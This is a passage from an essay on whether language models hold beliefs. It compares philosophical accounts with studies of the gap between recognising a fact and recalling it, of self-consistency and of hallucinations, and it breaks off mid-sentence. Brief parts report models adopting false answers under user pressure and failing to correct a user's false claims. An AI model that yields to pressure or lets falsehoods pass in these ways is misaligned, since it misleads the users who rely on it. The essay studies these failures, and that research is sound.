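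*Are language models rational?*, by the philosopher Thomas Hofweber and three computer scientists, draws a similar line between models. Dictionaries and tracks in the snow carry information about the world, but they don't know anything. According to Hofweber and colleagues, a model that has only learned to predict text has no beliefs either, even if it represents the world, because its internal states are correct when they help predict the text, whether or not the text is true. Its training text contradicts itself, so contradictory answers may be what it should have learned. If people then train the model further by rewarding truthful answers, its internal states may acquire truth as a goal, and could then be beliefs. Batson's book is therefore a better comparison for a model fresh from its initial training than for the assistants that most people use.

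Those assistants have been through both kinds of training, which makes their mistakes hard to interpret. Suppose some web pages wrongly say that the Stone Roses made their debut at the Boardwalk. A model that repeats this has learned its text well but failed to be truthful. Hofweber and colleagues think that to separate the two, researchers would need to train models on text whose consistency they control.

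Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, object to quickly inferring how a system works from what its training rewards. Evolution favoured reproduction rather than truth, yet people track the truth in many matters because it helps them. Learning to predict text might likewise lead a model to track the truth. Hofweber and colleagues anticipate this objection and reply that a true representation that serves only to predict text still isn't a belief. But if that reply rules out belief in models, it seems to rule it out in people too, since their capacity for belief came from a process that favoured reproduction.

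### From "yes" to a degree of belief

A model could also have beliefs that current methods fail to detect, which is a separate problem of measurement. In *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, Keeling and Street (2024) examine the common practice of attributing credences, or degrees of confidence, to language models. They think that researchers who do this mean it literally, that models plausibly have credences but nobody has shown it, and that the usual methods might fail to measure credences even if models have them.

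One way to measure a model's credence is to ask how confident it is that David Fincher directed *Fight Club*. Another is to ask "Who directed Fight Club?" 100 times and count the answers. If 95 of them name Fincher, researchers infer a credence of about 95 percent. A third is to give the model the statement that Fincher directed it, ask whether the statement is true or false, and read off the probability of the token "True".

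Counting answers to the "who" question measures open recall, and reading the probability of "True" measures probed recall. Keeling and Street don't discuss the recall gap, but it is a case where two of their methods give different results for the same fact. A model might name Oasis in 20 of 100 answers and still give "yes" a probability of 0.95 when the question contains the name.

Each method also has problems of its own. The count depends on the temperature, a setting that the user chooses. If x is the raw score that a model gives a token, the token's probability at temperature T is

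p = exp(x / T) / sum of exp(xᵢ / T) over all tokens

In the imagined list, at temperature T = 1, Oasis had a probability of 0.25, the Stone Roses 0.30 and nine other bands 0.05 each, counting each name as one token. At T = 0.5 Oasis rises to 0.36, and at T = 2 it falls to 0.16, although the model hasn't changed. Some sampling methods also leave out less probable tokens, which changes the frequencies again. Keeling and Street suggest sampling from all the tokens at the temperature used in training, usually 1, because that at least isn't arbitrary. They still see no established reason why the frequency of an answer should match the strength of a belief.

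The probability of "yes" raises a different difficulty. It belongs to a token, whereas a credence belongs to a proposition, so researchers need a rule for converting one into the other. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model asked the yes/no question about Oasis gives "Yes" a probability of 0.50, other ways of agreeing 0.10, ways of disagreeing 0.20, hedges such as "probably" 0.15, and irrelevant words 0.05. Keeling and Street consider three rules for turning such probabilities into a credence and reject them all.

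| Rule | Calculation | Credence that it was Oasis |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of "Yes" | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Probability of all ways of agreeing | 0.50 + 0.10 | 0.60 |
| Agreement as a share of agreement and disagreement | 0.60 / (0.60 + 0.20) | 0.75 |

The first rule ignores "sure" and "absolutely", which mean the same as "Yes". The second counts every irrelevant word as evidence against Oasis. The third avoids both mistakes but discards "probably" and "unlikely", which also express an opinion. Including them would require combining the probability of each word with the degree of confidence it expresses, and there is no known way to add a 70 percent probability of "Yes" to a 12 percent probability of "probably". The result also depends on the question's wording. "Did Fincher direct Fight Club?" and "Is it true that Fincher directed Fight Club?" mean the same thing, but models can give them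 different probabilities.

### Assent and dissent

The third rule is essentially the one that Hofweber and colleagues propose as a definition of credence for language models. They ask "Is it the case that p?", add up the probabilities of all the ways of assenting to p, do the same for dissent, and take

credence in p = assent / (assent + dissent)

They deliberately leave out hedges. A well-functioning speaker says "I'm certain" only when very confident, so the words should match the speaker's credence. If the words helped determine the credence, nobody could use the credence to check the words. They therefore treat "I am quite sure that p" as two statements, p itself and a comment on the speaker's state of mind, and count only p.

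This is a reasonable way to combine the two scales, but it works badly for a model that nearly always hedges. Suppose a model answers "probably not" 96 percent of the time, "yes" 3 percent and "no" 1 percent. The definition gives it a credence of 0.75 in something it almost always calls unlikely. This flaw is less serious in experiments that require a plain yes or no, but Hofweber and colleagues prefer not to build that requirement into the definition, because imposing it changes either the model or the text the model is responding to.

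Under their definition, if the model says yes with a credence of 0.95 when asked whether Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk, then it believes this with a strength of 0.95, whatever it answers when asked which band it was. On this view the model has the belief but fails to use it in the open answer, so the recall gap gives no reason to doubt that the belief exists.

The main argument for relying on yes/no questions is that they can be asked about every proposition, whereas only some propositions answer a natural "which" or "where" question. That makes yes/no questions convenient, but it doesn't show that they come closer to what the model believes. Hofweber and colleagues say they are defining *revealed* belief, which a model shows in its responses to questions, and that the definition fails for a model that lies. An open answer is also a response to a question, so they need another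 reason to exclude it.

Researchers can still use the definition to detect conflicting answers if they ask about more than one band. Suppose a model has a credence of 0.9 that Oasis is the band in question and 0.8 that the Stone Roses are. Only one band can be the right answer, so these credences are incoherent. Hofweber and colleagues use the Brier score to explain what is wrong with incoherent credences. The score is the sum of the squared distances between credences and the truth (1 for true, 0 for false), and lower scores are better.

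| What is true | Score with credences 0.9 and 0.8 | Score with credences 0.55 and 0.45 |
|---|---|---|
| It was Oasis | 0.65 | 0.41 |
| It was the Stone Roses | 0.85 | 0.61 |
| It was neither | 1.45 | 0.51 |

The second pair of credences is more accurate whatever the truth is. James Joyce proved in 1998 that incoherent credences always have a coherent alternative of this kind. Anyone who aims at the truth therefore has a reason to avoid incoherent credences, and Hofweber and colleagues apply this to models trained for truthfulness. A model with a strong yes-bias would have high credences in Oasis, the Stone Roses and Abba as answers at the same time. By this definition it believes too much, and it fails to meet a standard that applies to it.

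Keeling and Street would be more cautious about a gap between 0.95 and 0.20. If one credence lies behind both numbers, at least one method has failed to measure it, and we don't know which. If the model has no credences, neither number measures one. Either way, the gap isn't evidence that the model's belief is divided.

Elga and Rayo offer a solution that Keeling and Street don't consider. Each row of an access table can have its own credence, so 0.95 and 0.20 might both be correct. But if rewording alone also changes the probability, as it does with the *Fight Club* questions, Norby's objection applies again.

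### Four standards for a belief

Herrmann and Levinstein look for belief inside the model. They argue that behaviour is a poor guide to it, because models only produce text, don't plan far ahead and have no clear preferences. (The point about planning is weaker than it was in 2024, because models now carry out long tasks with software tools.) Researchers have complete access to a model's activations, so they can check whether it internally marks sentences as true or false and uses those marks in producing text. They might do this by training a small model, called an internal classifier, to detect such marks in the activations.

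A representation of this kind has to meet four standards to count as belief-like. Each is a matter of degree, so if the representation partly fails one, calling it a belief is less useful but not ruled out.

*Accuracy* requires the marks to be mostly right about things the model should know. The recall gap hardly threatens this, because an obscure fact about a Manchester club would be a poor test item, and a model that confirms the name may well have marked the statement about Oasis correctly. Accuracy alone is also too weak to identify belief. Levinstein and Herrmann tested classifiers that had been over 80 percent accurate on common facts. The classifiers' accuracy fell to between 40 and 60 percent when the test included sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", so they had not been detecting only truth.

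*Coherence* requires the marks to fit together. If the model marks "A is to the left of B" as true, it should also mark "B is to the right of A" as true and the denial of either as false. The marks should also extend to sentences joined by "and" or "or". "Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk" and "The Boardwalk was the venue for Oasis's first gig" should receive the same mark. A model that marked both of these true and the matching statement about the Stone Roses false would be coherent, even if it couldn't name the band. The gap between confirming a fact and producing it threatens coherence only when the model's answers conflict.

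Herrmann and Levinstein value coherence partly because it lets us see the model as viewing the world in roughly one way. If the model gave very different scores to equivalent sentences, they write, we would have to ask what it really believes. Batson thinks it is a mistake to ask that question about a book, and the fragmentation view rejects the question's assumption that there is a single belief to find. Lewis could have two views of Princeton, each coherent, without having a single coherent view overall. So a failure of coherence can be evidence against a single unified belief, but it leaves open whether the model has two beliefs or none.

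*Uniformity* requires the same method of reading the marks to work across subjects, whether the sentence is about cities, numbers or bands. This requirement is mostly practical, because a representation that needed a new method for every subject would be of little use to researchers. The recall gap concerns two questions about one subject, so it doesn't bear directly on uniformity. Some evidence against uniformity comes from Marks and Tegmark, who found that models seem to represent truth differently in positively and negatively worded statements, even when both are about cities.

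*Use* requires the model to rely on its marks when it decides what to write. The gap threatens this standard most. In one of Herrmann and Levinstein's examples, a model recommends taking an umbrella in the rain. Researchers then alter the activation for "umbrellas help keep people dry" so that the model marks the sentence as false. If the model now recommends a newspaper instead, it was evidently using the original mark. Researchers could alter the mark on the statement about Oasis in the same way. If this changed the model's reply to the yes/no question but not what it said about Oasis's early career, the model would be making very little use of the mark.

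Even so, failure on the which-band question doesn't clearly show that a model fails to use its marks. A model can mark a sentence as true or false only if something in its processing represents that sentence. The which-band question doesn't contain the statement that it was Oasis, so the model can't mark that statement as true until the name comes up in its processing. A model might make full use of its marks whenever a candidate appears and still fail because the right candidate never does. It would be much stronger evidence of a failure to use them if the model represented the statement that it was Oasis, marked it as true and then answered "the Stone Roses".

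### A fact and its neighbours

A model that always confirms Oasis may have memorised one sentence, or it may know the fact in connection with other things it knows. Asking the same question 100 times can't distinguish the two. *Illusions of Confidence?*, a paper of January 2026, proposes a neighbour-consistency test, which checks whether the model also answers related questions correctly. It reports that even when a model always answers a question correctly, mildly misleading context can make it answer wrongly, and that this happens less with facts for which it also answers the related questions correctly.

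For the Boardwalk gig, neighbouring questions might include which city Oasis first performed in, who sang for the band, what kind of place the Boardwalk was, and whether the Stone Roses formed before or after Oasis. If two models both accept Oasis every time, but one answers nine of ten neighbouring questions correctly and the other only two, there is a better case that the first believes the fact and the second has memorised an isolated answer. This helps specify how a believer differs from a book. It also makes the gap between confirming the name and producing it less important, because a model could answer the neighbouring questions well and still fail to produce the name.

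Correct answers about neighbouring facts don't prove that the facts are connected. Oasis is a famous band, and a model could have memorised ten separate sentences about it. A stricter test would change one fact and check whether the model's related answers change to match. A researcher could tell the model to suppose that the Boardwalk had been in Leeds, then ask in which city Oasis first performed. A model that answers "Leeds" has used the connection between the venue and the gig. One that answers "Manchester" may have memorised the band's first city separately, or may have ignored the instruction.

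### Belief without a perfect record

Goldstein and Levinstein partly answer the sceptics. They argue that language models have robust internal representations of the world by the standards of several leading philosophical theories, and that familiar objections, such as the claim that models only repeat patterns in text, don't show otherwise. They leave open whether models also have the stable dispositions to act that belief seems to require. The recall gap bears mainly on these dispositions. A model that confirms the answer "Oasis" but can't produce the name itself may represent the fact and still lack some of the dispositions we expect of someone who believes it.

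Eric Schwitzgebel's account of belief, on which Elga and Rayo drew for their heuristic, lets us say this without choosing between belief and no belief. On this account, a person can partly fit the pattern of dispositions that goes with a belief. Suppose someone is slowly forgetting an old neighbour's surname. At first she recalls it immediately, then only with effort, then only when someone says it, and eventually not at all. There is no particular day on which she stops believing that the neighbour had that name. Partway through, we can describe her accurately by saying which parts of the pattern she still fits.

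The same could be true of a model that confirms the name Oasis but can't produce it. This view differs from the sceptics' position because partly believing something is a real condition that affects what the model will do. It also differs from the fragmentation view because a person can be forgetting a name without having two stores of belief.

Schwitzgebel's pattern is harder to apply to AI because it includes thoughts and feelings, such as surprise on finding that the belief was false, as well as outward behaviour. If models have no feelings, they can't match the whole human pattern, even for facts that they recall perfectly. A purely behavioural version would avoid this problem, but the state it describes would be close to what Chalmers calls quasi-belief.

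### Would people meet the same standards?

People also recognise names that they can't produce. Lucille couldn't name the youngest von Trapp child, but she recognised the name Gretl and was sure it was right. If the recall gap alone were enough to rule out belief in a model, it would rule out Lucille's belief too. She would do well on accuracy and coherence but have a lapse in use. Nobody knows whether she would meet the standard of uniformity, because nobody has found a single mark of truth in the human brain. Herrmann and Levinstein don't require one in people. They designed their standards for language models, and they accept that people have long succeeded in attributing beliefs to one another from behaviour. They also cite psychological evidence that human beliefs are not perfectly coherent, but regard them as coherent enough.

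The measurement objection seems easier to answer for people, because researchers can pay them for honest reports. One method described by Herrmann and Levinstein asks for a credence x in a statement and pays 1 − (1 − x)² dollars if the statement is true and 1 − x² if it is false. Someone whose real credence is c can expect to receive

c[1 − (1 − x)²] + (1 − c)(1 − x²)

which is highest when x = c, so honesty pays best. It isn't clear that a language model would care about the money, and it has no way to receive it.

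But this method would not settle which of Lucille's two responses shows what she believes. To ask for her credence that the child was called Gretl, the researcher has to say "Gretl", and hearing the name makes her recognise it. The payment makes her answer honest, but she is still answering a probed question. The usual way of measuring human credences therefore has the same limitation as the definition based on assent and dissent.

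Once someone has mentioned Gretl, Lucille will probably be able to produce the name the next day, whereas a model that has just confirmed Oasis may fail again in the next conversation. It can use the name for the rest of the current one, but unless it has some separate memory, the next starts from the same weights. Sceptics could argue that a belief should last longer than that. Herrmann and Levinstein doubt that attributing beliefs requires stability over time, and there is good reason to agree, because people with severe amnesia may need the same reminder every day but still have many beliefs.

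## Whether the two answers conflict or one is missing

A model that confirms the Oasis fact can still fail the which-band question, either by giving no name or by giving the wrong one. If it gives no name, its recall is imperfect, but nothing it says conflicts with the Oasis fact. If it confidently names the Stone Roses, it is more like Elga and Rayo's witness, who picks out bearded men but describes a beardless one, and the case for divided belief is stronger. A success rate counts both as failures, so it doesn't distinguish them.

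### Kinds of failure

The table below lists replies a model might give to the which-band question, assuming the model accepts Oasis and rejects other bands when asked about each by name.

| Reply | Example | What it shows alongside correct yes/no answers |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | "Oasis" | No gap for this question |
| Abstention | "I don't know" | Imperfect recall, or training that discourages uncertain answers |
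| Omission | A page about the Boardwalk that never mentions the gig | Very little, since the model may have had the name and left it out |
| Wrong, and different each time | The Stone Roses, then the Smiths, then the Charlatans | Probably guesses, and so imperfect recall |
| Wrong, and the same each time | The Stone Roses in every attempt | Perhaps a conflict, perhaps the top of a single list of candidates |

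Training partly determines whether a model abstains or guesses. Davidson and colleagues found that no Gemini 3 model could produce winning lottery numbers from before about 2010. Gemini 3.1 Pro declined to answer, while the smaller models gave wrong numbers. All of them lacked the same information, so it would be odd to say that only the smaller models had conflicting beliefs about the lottery.

Hallucination researchers have begun to separate these outcomes. The labelling rules in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (2026) count an answer as a hallucination if it names a different person, value or fact from the reference answer, but not if it is vague, incomplete or a refusal. This distinction is right, but the rules compare an answer with the truth, whereas a conflict in belief is between two of the model's own answers. If a model wrongly names the Stone Roses and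 also accepts that answer when asked about it, it has made a mistake but has not contradicted itself.

Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, compare a model's answers with one another. They set aside expressions of uncertainty and classify the confident errors. An error is a "semantic illusion" if any equivalent way of asking gets the correct answer, meaning that the model has the knowledge but applies it inconsistently. Otherwise it is a "confabulation". Errors can easily qualify as illusions, because one correct answer is enough. A model that named Oasis at random in one answer out of five would do so at least once in most sets of eight attempts, and its other answers would then count as illusions.

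A success rate can combine several kinds of failure. *Knowledge After Collapse* (Dutta, Patil and Bajaj, 2026) tested small open models on facts they could state correctly in reply to two different wordings. Each model then received messages from a user insisting on a false answer until it adopted that answer. With the whole conversation still in view, the model was asked the original question again and told to disregard earlier claims. In 126 such cases, it gave the correct answer 68 times, endorsed the false one 20 times, abstained or hedged 36 times and said something else twice. Only about a third of the 58 failures repeated the false answer. The proportions may differ when no user has applied pressure, but there is no reason to assume that most failures to give the correct answer are contradictions.

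### Teaching a model an invented fact

Davidson and colleagues wrote ten paraphrases of each of their 150 invented facts, such as the one about Hoibalbali curing Blue Striped Axzazari. They trained eight open models on these paraphrases, two sizes from each of four families (Gemma 3, Qwen 3, Phi-4 and Llama 3.2), with between 3 and 14 billion parameters. The training text contained no questions. After each pass through it, they asked the models to produce each fact and to judge it.

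To guard against yes-bias, they also put each yes/no question in two forms, one asking whether the answer was correct and the other whether it was incorrect, so a model that always replied "True" would be right only half the time. As a further control, they asked questions such as whether Hoibalbali cures malaria. The models' accuracy on these stayed close to where it had been before training, so the models had not simply learned to affirm any claim about Hoibalbali.

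Verification improved before open recall in every model and in all six subjects, including medicine and politics. For part of the training, a model could confirm facts well above chance while producing almost none of them. This gap usually closed with more training, and faster in larger models, but the smallest Phi-4 model still had one at the end. Training progress is usually measured by how well the model predicts the training sentences. That measure improved steadily throughout and did not show when the gap opened or closed.

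The failures at this stage look like missing answers, because no training sentence gave the disease another cure. However, the grading checked only whether the correct name appeared in the reply, so "I don't know" received the same mark as the name of a different invented drug. The malaria question is also an easy control, since a model could reject Hoibalbali just because an invented drug doesn't belong with a familiar disease. Rejecting a second invented drug as the cure for Blue Striped Axzazari would be harder, and would show that the model had linked the right drug to the right disease.

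Davidson and colleagues next trained the models on about 1,000 sentences of unrelated facts from Wikipedia. Open recall of the invented facts collapsed quickly. Verification declined more slowly and then levelled off, at a higher level in larger models and in those trained longer on the invented facts. The models also became steadily worse at predicting the original sentences, which matched the loss of open recall but not the levelling off of verification.

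This looks much like forgetting an old neighbour's surname. The new sentences didn't mention the invented diseases, so they didn't contradict what the models had learned about them. If the recall gap in ordinary models comes mostly from thin coverage in training or from later training on other things, it is a sign of weak memory and gives little support to the idea that the models' beliefs are divided.

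### When the answer changes

The third experiment did introduce a rival answer. Once a model had learned a fact, Davidson and colleagues replaced the answer in all ten paraphrases and continued training on the new versions only. The models soon gave the new answer to the open question and almost stopped giving the old one. But when asked about each answer by name, they accepted both, which Davidson and colleagues call a "multi-verse" state.

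The model could have two bodies of belief, one containing the old cure and the other the new, but there are at least three other explanations. The model might say yes to any candidate. It might treat both claims as true, since a disease can have two cures and no training sentence withdrew the first. In Bendaña and Mandelbaum's example, by contrast, the people who kept blaming the oil paint had read a retraction. Or the model might rank the new cure above the old one in a single list and confirm both because its threshold is low enough. The old and new answers could also be true at different times, as with the holder of an office, and the training sentences in this experiment didn't indicate which came later.

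Each explanation predicts something different about further questions.

| Why the model accepts both | Further question | Expected reply |
|---|---|---|
| Yes-bias | Is a third invented drug, absent from the training text, the cure? | Yes |
| Both claims can be true | Does the disease have more than one cure, or has its cure changed? | Yes |
| One list with a low threshold | Which of the two is the cure? | The new one, whatever the wording |
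| Conflicting beliefs | Can there be more than one cure? | No, although the model accepts each when asked separately |

Davidson and colleagues' controls count against a general yes-bias, because accuracy on questions like the one about malaria hardly changed during the update. The experiment doesn't distinguish between the other explanations. Facts that allow only one answer would be more informative. Many bands could have played their first gig at the Boardwalk, but Oasis can have played its first gig at only one club. Suppose a model learned that the gig was at the Boardwalk, then learned that it was at another club, and afterwards accepted both claims, which can't both be true. This would show a conflict rather than a low threshold only if the model also relied on different clubs for different tasks, perhaps by giving directions to one and writing a history of the other.

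### Songs that held the same place on the chart

Davidson and colleagues looked for a similar effect in frontier models using the Billboard Hot 100, a weekly ranking of the most popular songs in the United States. One song holds each position in a given week, so only one answer can be right. They asked GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 models whether a particular song had held a particular position in a particular week. Some of the false candidates were other songs chosen at random from the top ten. The rest had held the same position one, three or five weeks earlier or later.

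The models were worse at rejecting songs that had held the position in another week than at rejecting random songs. A yes-bias alone should have led them to accept both kinds equally often. In a statistical analysis that also allowed for the year and the distance in weeks, the odds of a correct rejection were 0.58 times as high for songs from other weeks as for random ones with GPT 5.4, and 0.63 times as high with Gemini 3 Flash. At these ratios, a model that rejected 80 percent of the random songs would reject about 70 percent of the songs from other weeks. The difference was largest for songs from the week immediately before or after, and it shrank as the distance grew. GPT 5.4 was more likely to accept songs from earlier weeks than from later ones, while Gemini 3 Flash accepted both about equally often.

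Davidson and colleagues take this as a trace of the multi-verse state, but it could also come from uncertainty about dates. A person who followed the charts might remember that a song reached number one in early summer but not in which week, and would then find it harder to reject that song for a neighbouring week than a song that never reached number one. The shrinking difference fits this explanation well. The model's answers would conflict only if it accepted two songs for the same position in the same week while also answering that only one song can hold that position. Error rates for separate false candidates don't show how often that happens.

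### Short answers and long ones

A model can also produce a fact in a short answer but not in a long one. In *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers*, Obaid ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš (2025) note that a model may correctly say when Einstein was born but fail to give the date in an account of his life. Comparing the two answers shows whether the demands of the task affect which facts a model produces, but the difference is not a recall gap, because both tasks test open recall.

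The researchers chose 600 Wikipedia topics, half from heavily visited pages and half from rarely visited ones, and had an OpenAI model write five short questions about each. For the Punic Wars, the questions included when the first war took place and who the famous Carthaginian general was. A long question then asked for all five facts at once. They put the 3,000 short questions and 600 long ones to 16 open models with between 1 and 12 billion parameters. Gemini-2.5-Flash marked the answers and agreed with a human marker on 92 percent of the short answers and almost 95 percent of the answers within long replies.

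Most models got between 30 and 50 percent of the facts right, and all but the two smallest did better with short questions. For 73 to 78 percent of the facts, a model was either right in both formats or wrong in both. (Two unrelated sets of answers, each 40 percent correct, would match 52 percent of the time.) The models got about a quarter of the facts right in only one format, usually the short one.

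Models got 51 percent of the facts right when they came first in the long question and 30 percent when they came fifth. Models were also more likely to answer correctly after several correct answers, and to make a mistake after several mistakes. Obaid ul Islam and colleagues describe this as momentum, but some of it would occur even if no answer influenced the next. A model that has learned a lot about the Punic Wars will tend to get all five facts right, and one that has learned nothing about an obscure branch of algebra will tend to get all five wrong.

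The study doesn't report how many of the failures were omissions and how many were contradictions. The marking model was told to mark a fact wrong in either case, and it returned only a 0 or a 1 for each fact. A long answer that left out the date of the First Punic War therefore scored the same as one that gave a false date. Some of the failures were probably false statements. The researchers later took 120 facts that a model had got right in only one format and matched them to passages in the long answers, and an omitted fact would have had no passage to match.

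The scoring also misses one kind of conflict. In the study's example, a model dates the First Punic War to 264–243 BCE in a short answer and to 264–241 AD in a long one. The correct dates are 264–241 BCE, and the study counts the two answers as aligned because both are wrong. That suits its aim of separating missing knowledge from unreliable retrieval. But anyone looking for conflicting beliefs would have to compare the two answers with each other as well as with the truth.

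Models may also leave out a correction. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) measures how often models object to a false claim, both when asked to verify it and when a user mentions it while asking for something else. Models that can identify the claim as false often fail to object when the user only mentions it, and when they do object, they may mix the correction with agreement. They object less often to a claim the user attributes to a textbook than to one attributed to a friend.

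Suppose a user writes, "The Stone Roses played their first gig at the Boardwalk, so what was the club like?" A model that describes the club without commenting on the gig has not confirmed the claim. It may be letting the remark pass, like the person in Norby's example who lets a friend call a tooth gold. If the model adds that the club launched the Stone Roses, that assertion is incompatible with what it confirms elsewhere. Counting missing corrections would treat the two replies alike, although the model resembles the witness only in the second.

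### Asking a model about its own mistake

When a model gives a wrong name, the most useful follow-up is a yes/no question about that name. Suppose a model is asked which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk and answers the Stone Roses. A researcher then asks in one fresh conversation whether it was the Stone Roses, and in another whether it was Oasis, the correct answer. The model can say yes or no to each, so there are four possible results.

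| The Stone Roses | Oasis | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts | Accepts | A single list with a low threshold, or a yes-bias |
| Accepts | Rejects | A consistent mistake, and no recall gap |
| Rejects | Rejects | A guess, or a single list with a high threshold |
| Rejects | Accepts | More than a single list with one threshold |

The last result is the decisive one because, as shown earlier, a single list with one threshold cannot produce it. This holds only if the wrong answer is the model's most probable complete answer, which greedy decoding doesn't guarantee. In the earlier example, the model named the Stone Roses (0.15) although Oasis was more probable (0.20). With a threshold between the two, that model would reject its own answer and accept Oasis using only one list. Researchers can avoid this problem by sampling many answers to the open question and testing the most common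 one.

The question must also have only one right answer. Rodriguez, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Improving LLMs via Validator-to-Generator Alignment*, show why with a model of an ideal agent that has one belief state and uses it both to produce answers and to judge them. The agent is unsure which set S of answers is correct, and gives each possible set a probability p(S). The probability that an answer y is correct is

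p_V(y) = sum of p(S) over all sets S that contain y

To produce an answer, the agent has to choose one member of a set. If π(y | S) is the probability that it chooses y when S is the correct set, then it produces y with probability

p_G(y) = sum of p(S) × π(y | S) over the same sets

The two can differ widely. Helium and oganesson are both noble gases, and an agent that knew this would accept either, but when asked to name a noble gas, it would say helium far more often. To correct for how common an answer is, Rodriguez and colleagues also measure p_G′(y), the probability that the agent gives y when asked for an *incorrect* answer, and compare the score log p_G(y) − log p_G′(y) with the agent's yes/no judgments.

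This allows an exception to the rule about rejecting one's own answer, because a single coherent belief state can produce that supposedly decisive result. Suppose the agent gives a probability of 0.4 that only the Stone Roses made their debut at the Boardwalk, and 0.6 that three other bands did instead, including Oasis. If it chooses evenly among the three, it names Oasis with probability 0.2 and the Stone Roses with probability 0.4, so the Stone Roses are its most common answer. But it thinks Oasis is correct with probability 0.6, so with a threshold of one half it accepts Oasis and rejects the Stone Roses.

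The exception disappears if every possible set contains a single answer, because π is then 1 and p_G equals p_V. "Where did Oasis play its first gig?" is therefore a better question for this test than the one about the band. Researchers would also need to count different names for the same thing as one answer, since a model might split its probability between "the Boardwalk" and "the Boardwalk club". Rodriguez and colleagues say that language models, unlike their ideal agent, have no internally consistent belief of this kind. The own-answer test would check something close to this for a particular fact.

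A few cases of the decisive pattern would not be enough, because verdicts vary from one attempt or wording to the next. There is a simple way to allow for this. Across the questions that a model usually gets wrong,

(share with only the truth accepted) − (share with only the model's own answer accepted) = (share of truths accepted) − (share of own answers accepted)

If the model works from a single list, its own answers rank above the true ones. It should then accept its own answers at least as often as the true ones, apart from sampling error, even if its verdicts are noisy. Suppose there are 200 such questions. A model that accepts 150 of its own answers and 120 of the true ones is consistent with a single list, even if it accepts the true answer and rejects its own in 20 cases. A model that accepts 60 of its own answers and 150 of the true ones is not, because it must have accepted the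 true answer and rejected its own in at least 90 cases.

### What existing tests have found

Li, Shrivastava and colleagues ran an early version of this test in *Benchmarking and Improving Generator-Validator Consistency of LMs* (2023). In their opening example, ChatGPT answers 15 to "what is 7+8" and then replies "False" to "7+8=15, True or False". They saw that a model could pass a simple consistency test by approving everything, so they varied which reply would count as consistent. For factual questions, they asked the model to write one correct answer and one misleading one, then had it choose between the two, shown in random order. When asked for Bruce Willis's real first name, a model might offer Walter as the correct answer and John as the misleading one.

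GPT-4 chose the answer it had offered as correct 95 percent of the time, GPT-3.5 90 percent, and Alpaca-30B, the weakest of the four models, 80 percent. Random choice would give 50 percent. On arithmetic, GPT-4's rate was only 76 percent. So these models, all now old, usually confirmed their factual answers and showed little sign of widespread conflict. But the test differs from the decisive one because it includes questions that the model answered correctly, where agreement is unsurprising. Also, when the model was wrong, the other option was its own misleading answer, which would seldom be true.

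Li and colleagues also showed that training can produce consistency. They kept only the pairs in which the answer and the verdict agreed, retrained Alpaca-30B on them, and raised its average consistency over six tasks from 60 percent to about 93 percent. High consistency after such training is therefore weak evidence that a model had one settled belief before it.

Later work replaced agreement with graded scores. *RankAlign* (2025) measures how closely a model's tendency to produce an answer tracks its tendency to accept it, across a range of possible answers. On questions about categories, such as whether a poodle is a mammal, the small model Gemma-2-2B had a fairly high correlation of 0.76. But a correlation over many answers is weak evidence about a single fact, and the helium example shows that even a fully consistent agent needn't have a correlation of 1.

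Two studies measured how often models reject their own mistakes and got very different results. In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) found that ChatGPT recognised 67 percent of its mistakes when asked about them separately, and GPT-4 recognised 87 percent. This is weaker evidence against a single list of beliefs than it first appears, because the mistakes were false claims the models made while defending a wrong answer they had already given. That answer made the false claim more probable, and it was absent when the researchers asked about the claim alone. Similarly, a person who invents an excuse and later admits it was false hasn't had two beliefs about it.

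The more recent study, *Can LLMs Detect Their Own Hallucinations?* (Kadotani, Nishida and Nishida, 2025), found that GPT-3.5 Turbo detected only 22 percent of its own false statements when it judged them immediately, and 58 percent when it first wrote out its reasoning. The lower figure is what we would expect from a single list, though a yes-bias would have the same effect. The higher figure is harder to interpret, because the reasoning adds text that the model didn't have when it made the statement. GPT-3.5 Turbo was also an old model by then, and newer ones may behave differently. The lower figure is consistent with the study of medical images described earlier, in which all six models were more likely to accept a wrong answer if it was their own.

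None of these figures pairs a model's judgment of its own wrong answer with its judgment of the correct answer to the same question. A model that rejects 58 percent of its mistakes might reject the correct answers just as often, in which case it would simply tend to reject answers, right or wrong. Researchers would need both judgments to settle the matter. These are easy to collect, and Davidson and colleagues' invented facts would be good material.

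Even the decisive result would not show whether the model had asserted the wrong name or only guessed it. One way to find out is to tell the model that a wrong answer will be penalized more than "I don't know". If it then abstains, the Stone Roses were a guess, and its answers don't conflict. A high probability for the name is less informative. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025) describes models that give wrong answers with high certainty to questions they are able to answer, after small changes to the prompt such as an introduction from a child who wants help with a school project. Certainty that depends on such details may not reflect any lasting view of the matter. The model most like the witness would keep naming the Stone Roses under many different introductions and despite the penalty, but would still reject them, and accept Oasis, whenever the question included the name.

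## Whether a cue or thinking brings the answer back

If a model has stored the Oasis fact but cannot retrieve it, a hint that leaves out the name should help it produce the name. A crossword solver stuck on a word ending in MT may write "dreamt" once someone supplies the D. The hint should also raise the chance of a true answer more than that of a false one, because a model that completes every hint with something plausible is guessing rather than remembering.

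### Supplying the first token

Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, tested this by starting the model's reply with the first token of the correct answer and letting the model continue by greedy decoding. If the question were which bassist helped to form Love and Money, the reply would begin "Bobby" and the model would have to add "Paterson". Some answers, possibly including "Oasis", are only one token long, so the first token gives the whole answer. The researchers left these questions, about a tenth of the English set, out of their main results.

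The study tested 16 open models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families, with between 270 million and 72 billion parameters, on about 12,000 English questions from three standard collections. With the hint, each model corrected between 22 and 49 percent of its errors. For all but the three weakest models, the figure was between 40 and 50 percent, and it didn't fall in the largest ones. Llama-3.1 70B made 3,058 errors without the hint. With it, the model corrected 46.7 percent of those errors but got 4.2 percent of its originally correct answers wrong.

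Starting the reply with arbitrary text doesn't help. A random token lowered accuracy by about 23 points on average, and a neutral opening phrase made almost no difference in the one model tested with it. In two Llama models, a plausible but wrong first token lowered accuracy by 7 to 15 points, which is unsurprising because a reply that starts wrongly seldom ends in the right answer.

The question and the weights stay the same when the model gets the hint. All the hint does is restrict the model to those of its own possible answers that begin with that token:

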